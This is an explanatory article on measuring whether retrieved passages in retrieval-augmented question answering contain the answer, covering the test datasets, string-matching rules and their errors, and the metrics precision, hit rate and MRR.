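# How often retrieved passages contain the answer in retrieval-augmented generation, and how this is measured

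## Retrieval-augmented question answering and four test datasets

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a search system and a language model. The search system fetches a few passages that look relevant to the question, and the language model reads them and writes an answer. This gives the model access to facts that it never learned, or learned badly. But the answer also depends on the search system, which returns the passages it scores highest, whether or not they contain the answer. Most measurements of how often they contain it use questions with short factual answers, because a program can then look for the answer in the text.

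### From question to answer

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, follow one question through such a system: "Who sings does he love me with Reba?" This is a real Google search that gets the song's title slightly wrong. The answer is Linda Davis, who sang the 1993 duet "Does He Love You" with fellow country singer Reba McEntire.

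The system searches a body of text called a corpus, which is usually split into passages shorter than a whole article. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used English Wikipedia from December 2018 as the corpus. They split it into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words and put the article's title at the start of each block, which produced 21,015,324 passages. These fixed blocks worked better than natural paragraphs. In a system that searches the web, a passage may be a paragraph from a web page.

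The component that picks passages for a question is the retriever. It takes the question and the corpus and returns k passages, where k is a small number that the designer chooses, often between 5 and 100. BM25, the traditional method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Newer "dense" retrievers compare lists of numbers instead. In the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built, one neural network turns the question q into a vector of 768 numbers, E_Q(q), and a second network does the same for each passage p, giving E_P(p). The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

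sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million in advance. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and retrieves the k highest-scoring passages. Training raises the score of a passage that answers a question above the scores of other passages. For datasets that do not mark a correct passage, the researchers trained on BM25's highest-ranked passage containing the answer string. String matching is therefore used to train some retrievers as well as to evaluate them.

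For the question about Reba, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used the dense retriever Contriever with k = 5, and they print the top three results. The first passage comes from the article on the song and names both singers. The second and third come from an article on the album "Reba: Duets". They mention the singers LeAnn Rimes, Trisha Yearwood, Carole King and Kenny Chesney, some of whom are Reba's duet partners, but the printed text does not mention Linda Davis.

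The generator, the language model that writes the answer, comes last. Here it was Gemma2-9B, a fairly small open model from Google. A generator normally reads all k passages at once, but the two researchers also gave it the passages one at a time to find out how useful each was. With the first passage it answered "Linda Davis", with the second Ronnie Dunn, of the duo Brooks & Dunn, and with the third Trisha Yearwood. It gave a name even with the two unhelpful passages, instead of answering that it did not know.

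### Open-domain questions with short answers

In open-domain question answering, the system gets a factual question and a large corpus, and has to find the evidence itself. In the older task of reading comprehension, the test supplies the paragraph that holds the answer. Several well-known datasets began as reading comprehension tests, and researchers converted them to open-domain tests by removing the supplied evidence. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) did this for five datasets in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. Each example in their versions has a question and a set of strings that count as correct answers.

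The questions are also short-form, meaning that a name, date, number or brief phrase is enough to answer them. For one dataset, Lee and colleagues enforced this by dropping every answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), reasoning that longer answers tend to look like extracts from a page. The remaining strings are the accepted answers, and a question can have several because one person or gene may go by several names.

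This format lets a program check passages quickly. The program standardizes case and punctuation, then searches each passage for each accepted answer. To do this by hand for the open version of Natural Questions, described below, people would have to read 361,000 passages (100 for each of its 3,610 test questions). The annotators who built that dataset spent 80 seconds on average on a question and its Wikipedia page. Even at a tenth of that time per passage, the reading would take about 800 hours, and it would have to be repeated for each new retriever.

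Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ASTUTE RAG*, cite this advantage when explaining their benchmark, which pairs questions from four datasets with passages from a Google search. They chose the datasets for variety. Two cover general knowledge, one covers biomedicine, and one leans towards obscure subjects. The datasets also differ in who wrote the questions and whether the writers could see the evidence, and both differences affect how hard the answer is to retrieve.

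### Natural Questions

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started from real Google queries of eight words or more that several people had entered within a short period. The researchers used simple rules to pick out the queries that looked like questions, ran each one through Google, and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. An annotator read that page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer inside it where there was one. For example, the short answer to "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" is "jet-black".

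The people asking had not seen the Wikipedia page and phrased their questions as search queries, so their wording often differs from the page's, which makes retrieval harder. The selection of questions makes it easier, because the open version keeps only those with a short answer. For each of these, a commercial search engine had already found a suitable Wikipedia page and an annotator had found the answer on it, so most questions that Wikipedia cannot answer never entered the dataset.

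### TriviaQA

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Enthusiasts had written the questions for people to enjoy, not to test software. A short example is "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has Landed?" (Jack Higgins). Many are longer and give several clues. One describes an Allied campaign to capture islands in the Aegean and asks which 1961 commando film it inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*).

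The researchers gathered evidence only afterwards, from Bing results and from Wikipedia pages about the people and things each question mentions. When they compared 100 questions with Wikipedia sentences that answer them, 41% differed mainly by synonyms and 69% had a different sentence structure. These differences make retrieval harder for a system that matches words, although the extra clues in the questions give it more words to match. The answers are easy to look for because about 93% of a sample of 200 were titles of Wikipedia articles. Each question also has many accepted answers, 13.7 on average against 1.2 in Natural Questions, according to Mao, He and colleagues (2020) in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*.

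The main release of TriviaQA leaves out evidence documents that lack the answer string, so it is unsuitable for studying failed retrieval. Open-domain studies generally use the unfiltered set of 110,495 questions and discard the evidence documents.

### BioASQ

BioASQ is a yearly competition in biomedical question answering that began in 2012, and its dataset grows with each round. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how biomedical experts write the questions from needs in their own work. The expert searches PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, then selects articles and marks the relevant snippets. The answer must rest on those snippets, not on personal experience. The expert discards any question that the literature does not settle. A typical question is "Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis?" (the Epstein–Barr virus).

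Only some of the questions suit a string check. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, count 6,009 questions of four types:

| Type | Questions | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 1,766 | One named entity, such as a gene or disease |
| List | 1,201 | Several named entities |
| Yes/no | 1,606 | "Yes" or "no" |
| Summary | 1,436 | None, only a paragraph |

String matching can check whether an abstract contains the answer only for factoid and list questions, which make up about half of the total. It doesn't work for yes/no questions, because the word "no" in an abstract doesn't show that the answer is no, or for summary questions, which have no specific string to look for. Even for factoid and list questions, it can miss an answer because the same protein may appear as "CaM kinase II" in one abstract and "CAMK2" in another, so the experts list as many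 synonyms as they can. Retrieval is easier because the evidence usually appears in several documents, with the dataset recording about ten relevant ones per question on average.

The competition also separates retrieval from answering. In one phase entrants must find their own evidence, and in another they receive material that the experts selected. Nentidis and colleagues report that most entrants in 2026 used RAG pipelines with several retrieval stages.

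### PopQA

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) generated the roughly 14,000 questions in PopQA from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They wrote one question template for each of 16 relations, such as place of birth, director or capital, and inserted the subject's name. One question, for example, is "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" (Sarajevo). Every object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation counts as an accepted answer.

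The researchers built this dataset to include little-known subjects, since the questions in older datasets such as Natural Questions are mostly about famous ones. They measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, and gave better-known subjects extra weight in sampling because obscure ones would otherwise have greatly outnumbered them. Each question contains little beyond a name and a relation, so the retriever has few clues if the name is common. The facts come from a database, so Wikipedia may not state them in a sentence, whereas for the other three datasets somebody had at some point looked for the answer in text.

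### Why a retrieval fails

When none of the k passages contains the answer, it may be missing from the corpus itself. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), a study of RAG systems in practical use, lists this case as "missing content". It can arise even with a source as broad as Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues removed tables, infoboxes and lists when they prepared their 21 million passages, yet tables made up 19% of the long answers that annotators marked in Natural Questions. Some of those facts will also appear in ordinary sentences, but no retriever can find the ones that don't. An old snapshot also lacks the current version of any fact that has changed since it was taken.

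In other cases the corpus contains the answer, but the retriever ranks the passage too low. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A suitable passage uses the word "villain" for Sauron, which a retriever that compares words does not match to "bad guy". Dense retrievers handle synonyms better but also make mistakes. For the question about Zijah Sokolović, Contriever's top result was a passage on Ali Sokol, a Yugoslav lung specialist born in Orahovac, and the language model gave Orahovac as the birthplace. A better retriever or a larger k may fix this kind of failure, while a gap in the corpus requires more text. It is not always easy to tell which has occurred. For example, the string "jet-black" surely appears somewhere in 21 million passages, but there may be no passage that describes Booth's hair.

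Retrieval problems can also come from the question. Wang and colleagues mention complex queries as a cause of poor retrieval, but ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for short factual questions. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, gives the example "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" The asker might want cities, counties or a general area. A passage that places the code in northern Virginia answers the question if the asker wants a general area, but counts as a failed retrieval if the accepted answers are names of cities. A PopQA question about Michael Shelley's occupation is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify which Michael Shelley is meant. The dataset accepts "singer-songwriter", but Contriever returned a passage about an applied mathematician of the same name.

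This kind of ambiguity is common in Natural Questions, even though annotators were told to reject ambiguous questions. Min and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, re-examined the open version and, according to *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), found that more than half of the questions were underspecified. That figure needs some care, since a question can have several right answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reserves the word for questions whose possible readings are incompatible. By that standard, the BioASQ question "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?" is clear and needs only a complete list of accepted answers. The Michael Shelley question has no right answer until someone decides which man it is about.

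## Checking a passage for the answer string

A program that checks retrieved passages tests only whether a passage contains an accepted answer, which is called an answer match. It cannot determine which Michael Shelley a question refers to. The check takes only a few lines of code, but versions differ in how they treat punctuation, accents and parts of words, and these differences affect which passages count as matches.

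### The procedure

Karpukhin and colleagues released their matching code together with their retriever. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, works as follows:

1. Take the passage and the question's accepted answers, and convert them to a single Unicode form. This form stores an accented letter as a plain letter followed by a separate accent mark. Without this step, a computer may treat two copies of "ć" as different characters.
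2. Split each text into tokens. An unbroken run of letters and digits is one token, and each punctuation mark or other symbol is a token of its own. Drop the spaces.
3. Put every token in lower case.
4. Compare each accepted answer with every run of consecutive passage tokens of the same length.
5. Return "yes" as soon as a run is identical to an accepted answer, and "no" if none is.

In symbols, an answer with tokens a_1, …, a_n matches a passage with tokens t_1, …, t_m if there is some position i where

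t_i = a_1, t_(i+1) = a_2, …, t_(i+n−1) = a_n

For the question about Reba's duet, the accepted answer "Linda Davis" becomes the tokens "linda" and "davis". A passage with the words "a duet with Linda Davis" matches, but one that calls her only "Davis" or lists her as "Davis, Linda" doesn't. The comparison doesn't use the question.

The code encodes accents uniformly but does not remove them, so "Beyoncé" does not match "Beyonce". The same file has a function that strips accents, but the matching function doesn't call it. Punctuation also stays in the text, as separate tokens.

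### Variants of the match

Searching for the answer's characters anywhere in the lower-cased text would find "Iran" inside "Tirana", the capital of Albania. Matching whole tokens prevents this but misses some harmless variations, such as plurals.

Another common approach uses the clean-up step that researchers apply when grading final answers. It comes from the evaluation script for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The step puts text in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra whitespace, according to the documentation for AllenNLP's *squad* module. Code on GitHub deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "jet-black" becomes "jetblack". The step works well for comparing two short answers, but it can have odd effects on a search through a passage. The table applies the three methods to some short examples.

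| Accepted answer | Text in the passage | Token match | Character match, lower case | SQuAD clean-up, then whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Tirana | No | Yes | No |
| neutron | neutrons | No | Yes | No |
| U.S. | US | No | No | Yes |
| jet-black | jet black | No | No | No |
| 32 | 32,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Who | a singer who | No | No | Yes |

The token match accepts "32" in "32,000" because the comma splits the number into separate tokens. The SQuAD clean-up avoids this error, but it also reduces the band name "The Who" to "who", which appears in many passages.

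Some datasets give their answers as regular expressions, search patterns that can cover several spellings at once. A second copy of the matching code on Hugging Face has a separate mode for these. It searches the whole text for the pattern, ignoring case, instead of comparing tokens. A pattern can match both "Mt. Vesuvius" and "Mount Vesuvius", but "Iran" will again match "Tirana" unless the pattern's writer marks the word boundaries.

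DSPy, a software library for building language-model systems, includes a ready-made function for this check. It normalizes the strings, applies the normalization from Karpukhin and colleagues' code to the passages, and returns "True" if any passage contains any accepted answer. Because the function gives one result for the whole set, researchers have to check each passage separately to calculate retrieval precision, the share of passages with an answer match. Two studies that both count passages "containing the answer" may therefore have used slightly different tests, and small differences between their figures may mean little.

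### How the string came to stand for the answer

The earliest large evaluations of open-domain question answering relied on human judges. TREC, a series of retrieval evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST, added a question-answering contest in 1999. Each system returned a short piece of text and the identifier of a document that supported it. From 2000, the judges could mark a response as "unsupported" if the text was correct but the document didn't show that it was.

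These judgments were hard to reuse, because a new system would return pieces of text that no judge had seen. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page describes answer patterns as "a partial solution", in which a program accepts any text that matches the pattern for the question. The page also warns that patterns cannot detect unsupported answers. Lin and Katz (2006) report that NIST supplied the patterns and its lists of relevant documents only for convenience, and that researchers used them in experiments because they had nothing better. Lin (2005) had concluded that these resources did not fairly assess systems that had not taken part in the original contest.

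Researchers have evaluated the retrieval step by itself. *A Data Driven Approach to Query Expansion in Question Answering* (2012) uses two measures from work published in 2004: the share of questions for which at least one retrieved text is "answer bearing", and the average number of such texts retrieved per question.

The neural systems of the following decade kept the string check but stopped using judges. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, retrieved five whole Wikipedia articles per question and counted a success if the answer appeared anywhere in them. Their retriever succeeded on 77.8% of SQuAD questions, compared with 62.7% for Wikipedia's own search engine. A whole article is much more likely than a 100-word passage to contain the string by chance, so these figures are a weaker sign that the retrieved text supports the answer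 than the same figures would be for short passages. The researchers also used string matching to create training data, pairing questions that came without evidence with retrieved paragraphs that contained the answer.

In the same year, Joshi and colleagues stated the assumption behind this practice when they built TriviaQA: if a document contains the answer string, it answers the question. They also gave a case where the assumption fails. For their question about the Allied campaign in the Aegean that inspired a 1961 commando film, one text contains the answer, *The Guns of Navarone*, but doesn't mention the campaign. It only describes the film as a 1961 war film and names its director. A generator might still produce the correct answer from that text, since the year and genre fit, but a reader could not confirm it.

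Later papers often assumed that a paragraph containing the answer string also supported the answer. In *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found the string in at least one of 100 retrieved paragraphs for about 86% of SQuAD questions. They described this as returning a relevant paragraph and concluded that retrieval was not the bottleneck in their system. In *Revisiting the Open-Domain Question Answering Pipeline*, Semnani and Pandey (2020) objected that the string check is too generous when the answer is a common phrase. They counted a paragraph only if a crowdworker had written the question from it, and concluded that retrieval and ranking were the bottleneck. Their system had an extra ranking stage, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, and their rule ignores other paragraphs that may answer the question equally well. Still,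 the difference in tests may explain much of the two teams' disagreement about what to improve.

Karpukhin and colleagues defined a retrieval success as a set of passages with a span "that answers the question", but their code can check only that the span is there. In training, they also used high-ranking BM25 passages without the answer string as negative examples. If such a passage gives the answer in other words, the retriever learns to rank good evidence lower. Sciavolino (2021) notes in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* that their retriever became the main one in many later systems. Sciavolino also turns the assumption behind the string check into a definition, calling a passage relevant if it contains the answer's token sequence.

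### Alias lists

The result also depends on how many names for an answer the dataset accepts. Mao and colleagues report an average of 1.2 accepted answers per question in Natural Questions and 13.7 in TriviaQA. The Natural Questions average implies that at least roughly four in five of its questions have only one accepted answer. If the annotator marked only "Mount Vesuvius", a passage about "the volcano Vesuvius" fails, but it would match if the list also included "Vesuvius".

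The two datasets differ less in practice than in their averages, because many aliases add no matches. Once "Vesuvius" is on the list, "Mount Vesuvius" and "Mt. Vesuvius" add nothing, since every passage that contains them also contains "Vesuvius". An alias helps only if it is shorter than the names already listed or uses different wording. Short aliases are also the most likely to match the wrong passages. Adding a person's surname to the list, for example, picks up passages that use only the surname, but also passages about other people who share it.

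Long answer lists therefore reduce missed answers (passages that answer the question without matching a listed string) but increase false matches (passages that contain a listed string without answering the question). If the same retriever scores higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, part of the gap may come from the answer lists rather than from better passages.

### Matches that a reader would reject

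Lin and Katz built a small test collection by reading news articles for 110 of the TREC questions, and it has good examples of false matches. For the question of which volcano destroyed Pompeii, they searched for articles with both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius" and sorted them by hand. One article says that Vesuvius erupted in A.D. 79 and buried the city. Another says that Pompeii was pagan when Vesuvius erupted, but not that the eruption destroyed it. A third, about winemaking in the region, mentions vineyards near the ruins and grapes that grow on the volcano's slopes. The program returns "yes" for all three, but the researchers accepted only the first. Also requiring a keyword from the question would not have helped, because all three articles contain both names.

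Common names cause more false matches. One TriviaQA question is about Madame Bovary's first name, Emma. Any passage about Emma Thompson or Emma Watson matches, though a reader would reject it. Years cause the same problem. For "What year was Alaska purchased?", a passage on the founding of Canada matches because both happened in 1867. Small numbers are even worse. Chen and colleagues use the question of how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century. The answer is 32, so the token match accepts a passage about an Ottoman army of 32,000 men.

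The program also does not account for negation. For the BioASQ question about the cause of infectious mononucleosis, the retriever might return an abstract about patients with similar symptoms who tested negative for Epstein-Barr virus. The program would return "yes" because the abstract contains the virus's name, but a reader would learn only that these patients did not have the virus.

Readers sometimes disagree about whether a passage contains the answer. One article in Lin and Katz's collection says that the US Secretary of State reached an agreement with Russia in 1867 to purchase Alaska. Most people would accept this as an answer, but Lin and Katz note that such a purchase can take years to complete. Two assessors independently sorted the articles for 27 questions and agreed on about 84% of the articles. With this much disagreement, a string check cannot match every reader's judgment.

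*Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) adds a second test to remove false matches. A question-answering model reads each passage together with the question, and the passage counts as relevant only if the model's answer is an accepted one. This should reject the article about winemaking, unless the model guesses "Vesuvius" because the article mentions no other volcano. The test can also reject good passages that the model misreads, and it does not recover answers that the string check missed, because passages without the string still count as irrelevant.

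### Answers that the program misses

The result of the comparison can depend on how a date is formatted. Suppose the accepted answer to "When was Hurricane Hugo?" is "September 1989". A passage containing "22 September 1989" matches because the month and year are next to each other. A passage containing "September 22, 1989" does not, because the day and a comma come between them, even though a reader would accept either date.

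The program can miss a correct quantity or accept a wrong one. Joshi and colleagues give "9 kilometres" as an example of a numerical answer in TriviaQA. The program misses "9 km", "nine kilometres" and the American spelling "9 kilometers", but it accepts "1.9 kilometres" because it splits "1.9" into the tokens "1", "." and "9".

For biomedical questions, the result depends on the experts' lists of synonyms. An abstract that calls the mononucleosis virus "EBV" or "human herpesvirus 4" matches only if those names are on the list. Even the full name can fail to match, because some journals print "Epstein–Barr" with an en dash and others with a hyphen, and the procedure treats these as different tokens.

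*Open-Domain Question-Answering for COVID-19 and Other Emergent Domains* (2021) describes a looser check for this kind of text. It splits each retrieved document into sentences and tests each one using keyword matching and similarity of meaning, with thresholds that depend on the answer's length. A document counts as containing the answer if any sentence meets at least one of three conditions. This check can catch paraphrases, but someone has to choose the thresholds, and a sentence can be close in meaning to the answer but name the wrong drug or gene.

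Whether a passage answers a question can depend on what the reader already knows. For a question about where the basketball player Allen Iverson went to college, Lin and Katz found articles that called him a "Hoya", the nickname for athletes at Georgetown University. A basketball fan would say that such an article answers the question, but the program returns "no" if the article never mentions Georgetown. The assessors' judgments of these articles varied greatly.

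### Yes/no questions and lists

For a yes/no question, the program's result depends mostly on which answer is correct. Medical abstracts often contain the word "no", in phrases such as "no significant difference", but rarely contain "yes". The program would therefore report successful retrieval for many questions whose answer is "no" and failure for nearly all those whose answer is "yes", whether or not the passages answer the question.

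The basic procedure treats the accepted answers as alternatives and stops at the first match. This works when the answers are different names for one person, but not when a question has several answers. For "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?", a passage that names only one drug, and so answers only part of the question, gets the same "yes" as a passage that names them all. To measure partial answers, a program would have to count how many of the drugs appear, and the dataset would have to distinguish two names for one drug from two different drugs. Other retrieved passages may name the missing drugs, so it makes more sense to check completeness across all the retrieved passages together than in each one separately.

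### Which answers suit the test

String matching works best when the answer is a distinctive name that is nearly always written the same way. "Zijah Sokolović" or "The Guns of Navarone" will seldom appear in a passage about something else. TriviaQA has many answers like these. Of the answers in Joshi and colleagues' sample that were Wikipedia titles, 32% were people, 23% places and 5% organizations. The remaining 40% were a mix that includes everyday words such as "barber" and "soup", for which a match is much weaker evidence that the passage answers the question. About 4% of the whole sample were numerical.

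In PopQA, the reliability of string matching depends on which relation the question asks about. A film director's name is usually distinctive, but an occupation such as "politician" appears in a huge number of biographies, so it can match a passage about someone else. "Singer-songwriter" also fails to match "singer and songwriter". Many Natural Questions answers are names too, but its short lists of accepted answers include few variants of dates and descriptive phrases.

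BioASQ is probably the hardest of the four to check in this way. Long names of diseases and proteins rarely appear by chance, but they have many variants. Gene symbols are short and can match ordinary words. For example, mutations in the gene WAS cause Wiskott–Aldrich syndrome, an immune disorder. If "WAS" is an accepted answer, the program lowercases it and finds it in almost any abstract written in the past tense.

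## Retrieval precision, hit rate and miss rate

The string check gives a yes or no for each retrieved passage. Researchers can summarize these results by calculating the share of passages that match, or by counting the questions that have at least one matching passage. The same retriever can look very different depending on which measure they use.

### Definitions

Suppose a test has N questions and the retriever returns k passages for each. Let m_q be the number of passages with an answer match for question q. The retrieval precision for that question is

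precision(q) = m_q / k

Wang and colleagues use this definition with k = 10, so a question's precision can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The mean precision for the whole test is the average over its questions:

mean precision = (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_N) / (N × k)

This is also the share of all retrieved passages that match, because every question has the same k. It measures what fraction of the passages given to the generator contain an accepted answer.

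For the hit rate, a question counts as a hit if m_q is at least 1, whether one passage matches or all of them do:

hit rate = (number of questions with m_q ≥ 1) / N

miss rate = 1 − hit rate = (number of questions with m_q = 0) / N

The hit rate measures how often the generator receives the answer string at all. Mao and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the share of questions that an extractive reader can answer. An extractive reader copies its answer from the retrieved text, so it cannot give an answer that isn't there. The bound doesn't hold for a generator that writes its own answer, because it may be able to answer correctly without any passages.

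Neither measure depends on the order of the k passages. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does. If the first matching passage for question q is in position r_q, the question scores 1/r_q, or 0 if none of the k passages matches. MRR is the average of these scores:

MRR = (1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + … + 1/r_N) / N

It shows how near the top the first match tends to be. This is useful when a person reads down a list and stops at the first good result, but a generator normally reads all k passages. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to ranking measures in general, pointing out that a list of 100 results can get a perfect ranking score because its one relevant item comes first, even though the language model still has to read the other 99. Order does have some effect on generators. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) improved the answers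 by placing the highest-scoring passages at the beginning and end of the input, although the gain was negligible when there were few passages.

All these formulas assume that the retriever always returns k passages. A search engine may return fewer, and published definitions of precision then use different denominators. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark that combines text and images, divides by k, while ranx's *Metrics*, a documentation page for an evaluation library, divides by the number of documents retrieved. If a search for ten passages returns only six and three of them match, precision is 30% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

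### An example with four questions

Two retrievers, A and B, each return five passages for the same four questions. The table gives the number of matching passages for each question.

| Retriever | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean precision | Hit rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 100% | 0% |

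Each retriever returned 20 passages, 6 of which matched, so their mean precision is the same. But A returned no matching passage for two of the four questions, while B returned at least one for every question.

B looks better if the generator can pick out one good passage from five. A generator that often uses the wrong passages might do better with A on question 3, where four of the five passages match, but it would have no evidence for questions 1 and 2. The hit rate doesn't reflect A's advantage on question 3, and A's two misses can't be seen from the mean precision.

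MRR depends on the rank of the first matching passage for each question, which the table doesn't show. Suppose B's only matching passages for questions 1 and 2 are in fifth place, and its first matches for questions 3 and 4 are in first place. Its MRR is then (1/5 + 1/5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.6. Moving the two fifth-place passages to first place would raise the MRR to 1 without changing the precision or the hit rate.

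A simple equation connects precision and hit rate. Questions without a match add nothing to the total number of matches, so

mean precision = hit rate × mean precision among the hits

For A this is 50% × 60%, and for B it is 100% × 30%. Each hit has at least one matching passage and at most k, which limits how far apart the two measures can be:

mean precision ≤ hit rate ≤ k × mean precision

Mean precision only loosely limits the hit rate. With k = 10 retrieved passages per question, a mean precision of 5% is compatible with any hit rate from 5% to 50%, and a mean precision of 30% with any hit rate from 30% to 100%. A paper that reports only one of the measures therefore leaves the other largely unknown.

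### The gap in published results

Lee, Wettig and Chen (2021), in *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too*, report both measures for two retrievers on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. One is Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), from Karpukhin and colleagues. The other, DensePhrases, stores vectors for many phrases in each passage and gives the passage the score of its best phrase. Both searched the same 21 million blocks of Wikipedia text, and the versions in the table were trained on several question-answering datasets.

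| Retriever | Dataset | Hit rate, k = 1 | Hit rate, k = 5 | Hit rate, k = 20 | MRR, k = 20 | Mean precision, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Natural Questions | 44.2% | 66.8% | 79.2% | 0.542 | 17.7% |
| DPR | TriviaQA | 54.6% | 70.8% | 79.5% | 0.617 | 30.3% |
| DensePhrases | Natural Questions | 51.1% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 0.593 | 22.7% |
| DensePhrases | TriviaQA | 62.7% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 0.682 | 38.4% |

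With 20 passages per question, DPR has almost the same hit rate on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, 79.2% and 79.5%. Its precision is 17.7% on Natural Questions and 30.3% on TriviaQA, or about 3.5 and 6.1 matching passages per question. Among questions with at least one matching passage, the averages are about 4.5 for Natural Questions and 7.6 for TriviaQA.

The retriever and the corpus are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the questions and their accepted answers. TriviaQA's long alias lists and detailed questions both help. Its answers are also mostly subjects of Wikipedia articles, so other articles are likely to mention them. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

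The measures can also rank retrievers differently. On Natural Questions, DensePhrases has a top-20 hit rate half a point below DPR's, but its precision is five points higher. Two versions of DPR also differ in this way, though by less. The version trained only on Natural Questions has a slightly higher hit rate on that dataset (79.8%) and slightly lower precision (16.5%) than the version in the table.

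### What happens as k grows

Raising k adds passages from further down the retriever's ranking without removing any. A question with a match among the first 5 passages still has one among the first 20, so the hit rate can only rise or stay the same as k grows.

Precision can rise or fall as k increases. Suppose the passages in positions 1 and 4 match and the others don't. As k goes from 1 to 5, the question's precision is 100%, 50%, 33%, 50% and 40%. It drops with each passage that doesn't match and partly recovers with each one that does. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes the resulting graphs of precision against recall as saw-toothed.

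Averaging over many questions smooths this out. Let P_k be the mean precision with k passages, and let s_(k+1) be the share of questions for which the next passage, in position k + 1, matches. Then

P_(k+1) = (k × P_k + s_(k+1)) / (k + 1)

Mean precision falls whenever the next position matches less often than the average of the positions above it. This usually happens because retrievers put their highest-scoring passages first. For DPR on Natural Questions, the top passage matches 44.2% of the time, and the precision of 17.7% at k = 20 implies that positions 2 to 20 match only about 16% of the time on average. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figures are 54.6% and 29%. A retriever whose scores were poor at picking out the best passages might not show this decline, but Jin and colleagues observed it on Natural Questions with both BM25 and e5, a newer dense retriever.

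An older experiment covers a wider range of k. Saggion, Gaizauskas and colleagues, in *Exploring the Performance of Boolean Retrieval Strategies for Open Domain Question Answering*, tested several search systems on 362 factual questions from the 2003 TREC contest, using a corpus of about a million news articles. They used NIST's answer patterns to decide which passages matched. For each k they report the hit rate and the mean number of matching passages per question. Dividing that number by k gives the mean precision. These are the results for Okapi, a search system that uses BM25:

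| k | Hit rate | Matching passages per question | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 0.30 | 30% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 1.04 | 21% |
| 20 | 69.3% | 2.93 | 15% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 8.89 | 9% |
| 200 | 89.8% | 14.32 | 7% |

Retrieving 200 passages instead of 20 turned about a fifth of the questions from misses into hits, but it also added about 169 non-matching passages per question. The researchers mention that their answer-extraction program had scored worse with 200 documents than with 20, even though more of the questions had an answer in the text. The best k for a system is therefore not necessarily the k with the highest hit rate.

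Part of the rise in the hit rate is luck. Someone who drew passages at random would also get more hits by drawing more of them. If R of the M passages in a corpus match, the chance that k random passages include at least one match is approximately

1 − (1 − R/M)^k

Repantis and colleagues show that a high hit rate can be misleading when random selection would score almost as well. They tested BM25 on a collection of 11,314 newsgroup posts and counted every post from the right newsgroup as relevant, which gave about 572 relevant posts per query. With k = 10, BM25 had a hit rate of 94%, compared with about 40% for random selection. With k = 100, BM25 reached 100%, but random selection would have reached about 99%, so the perfect score was almost no evidence of BM25's skill.

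That was a deliberately extreme test. In a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, a distinctive name might appear in 100 of them, and 100 random passages would include it about once in 2,000 attempts. But if 1% of passages contained a common word such as "politician", 20 random passages would produce a hit 18% of the time, and 100 would do so 63% of the time. Expected precision would be 1% in both cases, since it doesn't depend on k. For questions about occupations, the problem is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because the retriever returns biographies more often than random selection would.

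### The precision ceiling

Even a perfect retriever can't return matching passages that don't exist. If R_q passages in the corpus contain an accepted answer to question q, then

highest possible precision(q) = min(k, R_q) / k

Low precision alone doesn't show that a retriever is bad, because the number of relevant passages in the corpus limits the precision it can reach. The Stanford NLP page gives the example of a query with 8 relevant documents in the collection, for which the best possible precision at k = 20 is 8/20, or 40%. If only one passage has the answer, a system that retrieves ten passages can score at most 10%. The same score would be poor if thousands of passages contained the answer.

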